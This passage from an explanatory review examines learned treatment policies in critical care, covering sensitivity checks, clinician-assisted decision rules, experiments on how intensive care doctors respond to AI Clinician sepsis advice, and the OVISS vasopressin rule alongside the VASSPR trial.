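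The individual numbers are less trustworthy than the overall pattern. Bonuses of 1.43 and 1.50 are almost the same, yet at Γ = 1.20 one policy did harm and the other helped. The full table of results gives no margins of error. The test estimate also assumes that exactly half of the women in the trial received hormones, but 50.2% did. If average systolic pressure is around 125 mmHg and the researchers did not centre it first, this imbalance would add about 1 mmHg to the result for a policy that treats everyone, which is larger than any effect in the table.

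### A gain that passed a sensitivity check

Sensitivity analysis addresses only the errors it models, as a recent stroke study illustrates. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applied offline policy learning to data from 44,894 patients in a South Korean stroke registry. The policies chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, and the reward was based mainly on disability three months later. When the reward also penalized early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

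This result passed a common check with an E-value of 18.4. The E-value measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, and values near 1 are weak. But Rhee then used a model to predict disability from each patient's condition before treatment, subtracted that prediction from the reward, and made the same adjustment to the deterioration penalty. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With disability after one year as the reward, a similar adjustment turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

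Rhee explains the fall by arguing that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were before treatment. But the adjustment, which subtracts a prediction made before treatment, should not change the true difference between two fixed policies, because both would treat the same patients and their values would decrease by the same amount. A fall this large suggests that the method of estimating values was inaccurate, or that the policies learned from the two rewards were different. The adjusted reward also omitted separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which could explain part of the change. Rhee presents the adjustment as a stress test, not as an estimate of the treatment's benefit. It works well as a stress test because a dependable gain should have remained after the adjustment.

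The E-value was less reassuring than it looked because Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error. A larger registry would therefore give a higher E-value even if confounding were just as strong. The meaning of Γ, by contrast, does not depend on the number of patients. Neither measure can detect a flawed reward or an inaccurate value estimate.

### Asking what the clinician would do

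*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) uses clinicians' unrecorded knowledge as information, whereas worst-case methods treat it as a threat to the analysis. Before the algorithm gives a recommendation, the clinician says which treatment they would choose, and the algorithm uses this choice along with the recorded characteristics. In the paper's intensive care example, the doctor says whether they would admit the patient to the unit.

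They prove that the best rule of this kind does at least as well, on average, as both the best rule based on recorded characteristics and the clinicians' actual decisions. The proof is short because the algorithm could always ignore the answer or always follow it. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) reached a similar result for rules that use the recorded decision-maker's action.

An analyst cannot simply add the intended treatment to the logistic regression. In ordinary records, clinicians gave the treatment they intended, so there are no patients for whom the two differ. Stensrud and colleagues get around this with a formula that needs the average outcome if everyone were treated. For patients whom the clinician would leave untreated, the average outcome with treatment is

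(average if everyone is treated − share treated × average among the treated) / share untreated

In the invented example, suppose a randomised trial in the same population shows that treating everyone gives an average of 0. The formula then gives (0 − 0.5 × 8) / 0.5 = −8 for the patients whom clinicians leave untreated. Treatment would therefore harm these patients, while it helps those whom clinicians treat by 8 points on average. The best rule is to follow the clinician, which recovers the full 4 points.

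The method can also identify patients whose treatment should not be left to the clinician. Suppose there is a second kind of patient, equally common and distinguishable in the records, whom the treatment always helps by 6 points but whom clinicians treat only half the time, at random. Actual care averages a gain of 3.5 points across both kinds. The best rule based on the records alone averages 3, because it gains 6 for the second kind and nothing for the first. Following the clinician for the first kind and treating all patients of the second kind averages 5.

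The records alone are not enough to learn this rule, however. They would put the average outcome under universal treatment at 8 instead of 0, and the formula would then wrongly imply that treatment helps everyone. Stensrud and colleagues show that the rule can be learned whenever the analyst can estimate the average outcome under each treatment despite the confounding. A trial can provide this estimate, and so can an instrumental variable, which affects the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, if further assumptions hold. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the clinician's intention adds nothing and the rule is the same as the ordinary optimal one. A true improvement from including the intention is therefore evidence that a confounder is missing.

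The method assumes that clinicians report the treatment they would actually have given. A clinician who knows that an algorithm will make the decision may give the question less thought, and one who wants a particular treatment may learn which answer leads the algorithm to choose it.

### Letting clinicians start and the algorithm take over

It is harder to get honest answers from clinicians when a patient needs many decisions. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that clinicians have little reason to form an opinion at every step if the algorithm keeps overruling them. They propose letting clinicians treat the patient normally at first. The algorithm then takes over at a time that can differ between patients, and it uses the patient's recorded history together with what the clinicians did or intended before the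 switch.

Laurendeau and colleagues prove that the best policy of this form does at least as well as both clinicians alone and the best algorithm that uses only recorded characteristics, and sometimes does strictly better. They compare it with actual care, which includes everything the clinicians knew, and distinguish this from baselines like those of Kallus and Zhou, which depend only on recorded characteristics. The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, but a policy estimated from limited data can fall short of it.

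This arrangement makes sense when the records improve over time. At first, a doctor sees symptoms and frailty that the database misses, but after a few days the database also includes the patient's response to treatment. In a 1998 anticoagulant trial described by Laurendeau and colleagues, doctors chose the dose for 79% of patients in the computer-guided group during the first three weeks. That group's clotting measurements were closer to the target than those of patients under standard care. The trial had no group in which the computer made every decision, so it cannot show how much the doctors' early choices contributed.

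To test the method, Laurendeau and colleagues simulated patients with chronic back pain and two treatment decisions three months apart, basing the simulation on a real trial. They fitted the policies to 1,630 simulated patients and scored them on another 20,000, with higher scores being better.

| Who decides | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians throughout | 9.80 | 8.64 |
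| Algorithm throughout | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Clinicians first, then the algorithm | 10.10 | 11.23 |

In the modified simulation, the researchers changed how an unrecorded factor alters the effects of treatment, and the combined policy's advantage over the algorithm alone grew from 0.22 to 0.68 points. The 95% intervals for the two policies do not overlap in either simulation. Some averages exceed 10, the best possible score on the real pain scale, so they are useful for ranking the policies but not for measuring pain relief. The researchers also gave their estimators the correct form of the model, which a hospital would not know.

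Learning such a policy without further assumptions requires data on patients whose clinicians chose the first treatment and whose second treatment was random. Neither ordinary records nor a separate trial includes such patients, so combining the two is not enough. Laurendeau and colleagues propose a trial in which patients start under normal care and, before each treatment decision, are randomly assigned to stay there or enter the randomised part. Once they enter, all their later treatments are random. For the two vasopressor decisions, ignoring patient characteristics, this design has seven groups, while a conventional trial that randomises both decisions has four.

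## Sepsis advice shown to intensive care doctors: does closeness help adoption?

A policy that gives advice can help patients only if doctors act on it. Weisenthal and colleagues propose relative sparsity partly to make this more likely. They describe the difficulty of justifying a new policy to decision-makers as a major barrier to adoption, and argue that a policy is easier to adopt if it has higher value, stays close to current care and changes few coefficients. They expect this to matter most in intensive care, where blood pressure treatment can affect survival within minutes. A policy with many changes might still be acceptable in primary care, where a doctor can prescribe a fairly benign drug and watch its effect.

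The claim that closeness helps adoption is a prediction about doctors, but the researchers tested relative sparsity only on simulated data and hospital records. No published study appears to have measured whether doctors follow a relatively sparse policy when shown one. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other treatment advice, mostly for sepsis. Doctors in these experiments might follow advice because it agrees with what they already do, because an explanation convinces them, or because they trust the evidence behind it. Relative sparsity could bring advice closer to what doctors already do and make it easier to explain, but it adds no evidence that a policy works.

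### The AI Clinician

Most of the sepsis experiments use the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from 17,083 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). An algorithm sorts patients into 750 states based on more than 40 measurements. For each four-hour period, the system recommends the combination of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses with the highest estimated value in the patient's state.

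In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system with a newer version of the database. The rebuilt system's estimated value was 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, within the range of 80 to 90 reported in 2018. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, with no discounting, 83.8 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%.

Critics doubted such estimates because the recommendations often departed from clinicians' understanding of good care and because the importance weighting could bias the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues had shown, with a similar policy, that such an evaluation can depend on very few patients. The rebuilt system considered any treatment that clinicians had given more than five times in a state, while the decision-point methods described earlier required at least 20 or 50 similar cases.

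Some of the departures came from how the system coded treatments. Its five fluid levels were based on quantiles of the recorded doses, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid, so the middle level was only 75 mL over four hours. One doctor in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues compared this dose to "sprinkling water on her".

### Twenty-four clinicians and four patients

The participants came from one hospital network in the eastern United States. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each reviewed the records of four real patients while thinking aloud, then decided whether to increase, reduce or not change the fluids and the vasopressor.

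The doctors received no advice for the first patient and a recommendation in words for the second. For the third, the recommendation came with a chart showing which measurements had determined the patient's state. For the fourth, the chart instead ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often clinicians had chosen each.

Participants made the recommended choice for both treatments in 30 of 72 decisions with advice (about 42%, whichever display they saw) and in 8 of 24 decisions without it (33%). If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −14 to 30 percentage points, so the study is too small to show whether the advice increased agreement.

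In the recordings, seven participants ignored the advice every time. Twelve adapted it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see if the patient improved. Three followed or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The advice had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions.

The published figures also allow a rough comparison of advice that matched usual care with advice that did not. In two of the four cases, the AI recommended what most of the senior doctors chose without advice. Participants made about 36 decisions with advice in these two cases and about 36 in the other two. Of the 30 decisions that matched the AI's advice, 24 also matched the senior doctors' majority choice and so came from the first two cases. The other 6 came from the other two. Participants therefore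 made the recommended choice about 67% of the time (24 of 36) when it agreed with the majority and about 17% (6 of 36) when it did not.

The closeness hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if everyone ignored the advice, because many participants would have made the majority choice anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the same cases with and without advice, in far larger numbers.

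The participants' comments give better evidence that advice that departs from usual practice can reduce trust. Eight said they would expect the system to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. One doctor reported "rapidly losing faith" in the system when it suggested a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure the doctor did not consider low.

However, a policy close to the average clinician may still differ from the practice of the doctor who receives its advice. Five participants, mostly experienced ones, compared the recommendations with their own practice. Some thought their colleagues gave too much fluid, so a policy close to those colleagues would repeat what they saw as a mistake. Showing other clinicians' choices also had mixed effects. It reassured four participants and helped persuade a fifth to give fluids instead of a vasopressor, but three others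 worried that it would teach beginners common errors.

Eleven participants also wanted information that the system did not have, such as an ultrasound or the response to raising the patient's legs, which helps to show whether fluids will work. When doctors use such tests in ordinary care, they are acting on unmeasured confounders. Their reluctance to follow the advice may be reasonable, and a policy with only one changed coefficient would still lack the information they wanted.

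### Explanations and prescriptions

Explanations improved the participants' opinion of the AI but did not clearly change their decisions. Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with words alone (95% interval 0.24 to 1.43). They found cases harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no advice. Every participant saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system could explain some of these differences.

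Nagendran and colleagues measured prescriptions in a larger experiment with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. For each of the other 12, the doctor saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best fitted the patient's assigned state. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

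| Information added | Average difference in fluid dose (mL/h) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (μg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.01) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The differences are measured from the doses doctors chose when they saw only the patient's data. They are absolute values, so ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to them. This may be why a difference of 70 mL/h was not statistically significant. The AI's recommendation did affect prescriptions, but adding the explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful were no more likely to follow the advice. A survey in which doctors say they like sparse policies would therefore be weak evidence that they would adopt them.

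The doctors rated randomised trials as more important than observational studies for their use of an AI system (3.33 versus 3.01 on a five-point scale, p = 0.011). Several participants in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said that their trust would depend on published validation, and some wanted a randomised trial. These are stated preferences, and neither experiment tested whether changing the strength of the evidence changed prescriptions.

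The explanations in both experiments covered why the system placed a patient in a particular state, whereas relative sparsity explains how a new policy differs from current care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* is a closer comparison. It describes a simulation with invented recommendations, some deliberately unsafe. One of its four types of explanation described how much higher the recommended treatment's estimated value was than the alternatives'. This compares treatments for one patient, but it does not show a doctor which part of a general policy has changed.

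An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to accept advice could do harm if the advice is wrong. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested this with descriptions of patients who needed an antidepressant. Clinicians saw correct recommendations, incorrect ones or none, with various forms of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues report that the explanations did not protect clinicians from the incorrect recommendations.

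Researchers could test relative sparsity directly by giving doctors identical recommendations and varying only the description, for example by listing one changed coefficient for some doctors and nine for others. Testing closeness separately would require varying the recommendations while keeping the explanation and evidence the same. Researchers would also have to decide how to present a policy learned with a KL penalty, since a doctor advised to treat a patient with a probability of 54% would still not know what to do.

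### A vasopressin rule far from current practice

The vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, known as OVISS, shows how far a learned rule can depart from current care when there is no penalty for doing so. Its rule would give the drug to nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did. Among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the clinicians chose vasopressin at some point, the starting hour matched in only 14% of cases.

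The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from three other databases. Every hour, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. The Bottom Line's critical appraisal, *OVISS*, points out that the learning algorithm could choose, without penalty, actions that clinicians had never taken in a given state.

The reward subtracted 20 points for death and added one for each hour survived, with further points for improvements such as lower lactate. According to The Bottom Line, a patient who left for an ordinary ward after 24 hours would therefore score the same as one who died in intensive care after 44. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave equal weight to the components of the reward, or when they used two-hour instead of one-hour periods.

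The odds ratio of 0.81 for death in hospital (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) compares hours when care matched the rule to hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. If the same reduction applied in every hour of a stay, a mortality of 40% would fall to roughly 34%.

But doctors decided when these patients started vasopressin, and they may have decided differently for patients whose infection was under control or who had received antibiotics promptly. The data included neither factor. The E-value was 1.46, meaning that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result if it was associated with both agreement with the rule and death, with risk ratios of at least 1.46 for each. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

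Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two checks for false associations and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but such checks detect only the kinds of bias they are designed for. Another problem is that the rule differs so much from current practice that few patients received care matching it for long. The researchers capped the largest weights, and The Bottom Line notes that they did not report how many weights this affected.

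The comparison with simpler rules was also less informative than it could have been. OVISS did better than rules such as starting vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 μg/kg/min, but clinicians usually start far earlier than that. *ABC'S of AI* suggests 0.25 μg/kg/min as a more relevant threshold. Without a comparison at that threshold, it is unclear whether the apparent benefit came from tailoring treatment to each patient or just from starting earlier.

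### Trial evidence on earlier vasopressin

A randomised trial has since tested earlier vasopressin, but not the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, called VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 μg/kg/min under the other. Each hospital switched strategies every month, and doctors could depart from the assigned strategy for any patient.

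Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports on a trial that matches this design. Among 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals, earlier vasopressin did not improve survival or recovery. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier use did not lower mortality. The protocol called for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, which is about the size of the effect OVISS suggested. The trial enrolled almost twice as many patients as planned.

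The result is evidence against simply starting vasopressin earlier. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 lie on either side of the median doses at which OVISS (0.20) and clinicians (0.37) started it. However, the learned rule also considers lactate, organ failure and time since the onset of shock, so it could still help if it identifies the right patients. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* similarly concludes from observational data that the severity of shock matters more than fixed time limits.

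The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician. No published randomised trial appears to have assigned patients with septic shock to either policy.

Newer systems have the same gap. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a policy for ventilator settings that accounts for intensive care doctors' preferences. Patients whose care was closer to the policy's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. Again, no one had assigned the patients to the policy.

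### Easy to accept, little to change

Advice that is close to current practice may not change much, even if doctors readily accept it. One participant in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues imagined a system that made the same decisions as the doctor 95% of the time and could run overnight without waking anyone. Such a system could save work, but it would improve treatment only in the other 5% of decisions, if at all.

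Agreement rates can therefore be a misleading measure of adoption. Suppose policy A recommends what doctors would have done anyway in 95 of 100 decisions, and they follow it in four of the other five. Policy B recommends what they would have done anyway in 60 of 100, and they follow it in eight of the other 40. Doctors' final choices match A 99% of the time and B 68% of the time, but B changes twice as many decisions. B therefore does twice as much good if each change brings the same benefit, though it may do twice as much harm if confounding has biased both policies.

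Closeness may be more useful for getting a policy into a trial. Peltan and colleagues chose two thresholds within the range of usual care, and the hospitals built them into their standard electronic orders. A rule that nearly triples the use of a drug would probably be harder to introduce this way.

The disadvantage is that small changes are hard to evaluate. Suppose a policy changes treatment for 5% of patients and lowers their mortality from 33% to 28%. Across all patients, mortality falls by only 0.25 percentage points, and a trial would need roughly 555,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the trial enrolled only the patients whose treatment would change, about 1,400 per group would be enough, although the hospitals would have to screen about 55,000 patients to find them. This is feasible if the policy changes care in a few clearly defined situations. But a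 KL penalty usually shifts every patient's treatment probability slightly, so there may be no distinct group to enrol.
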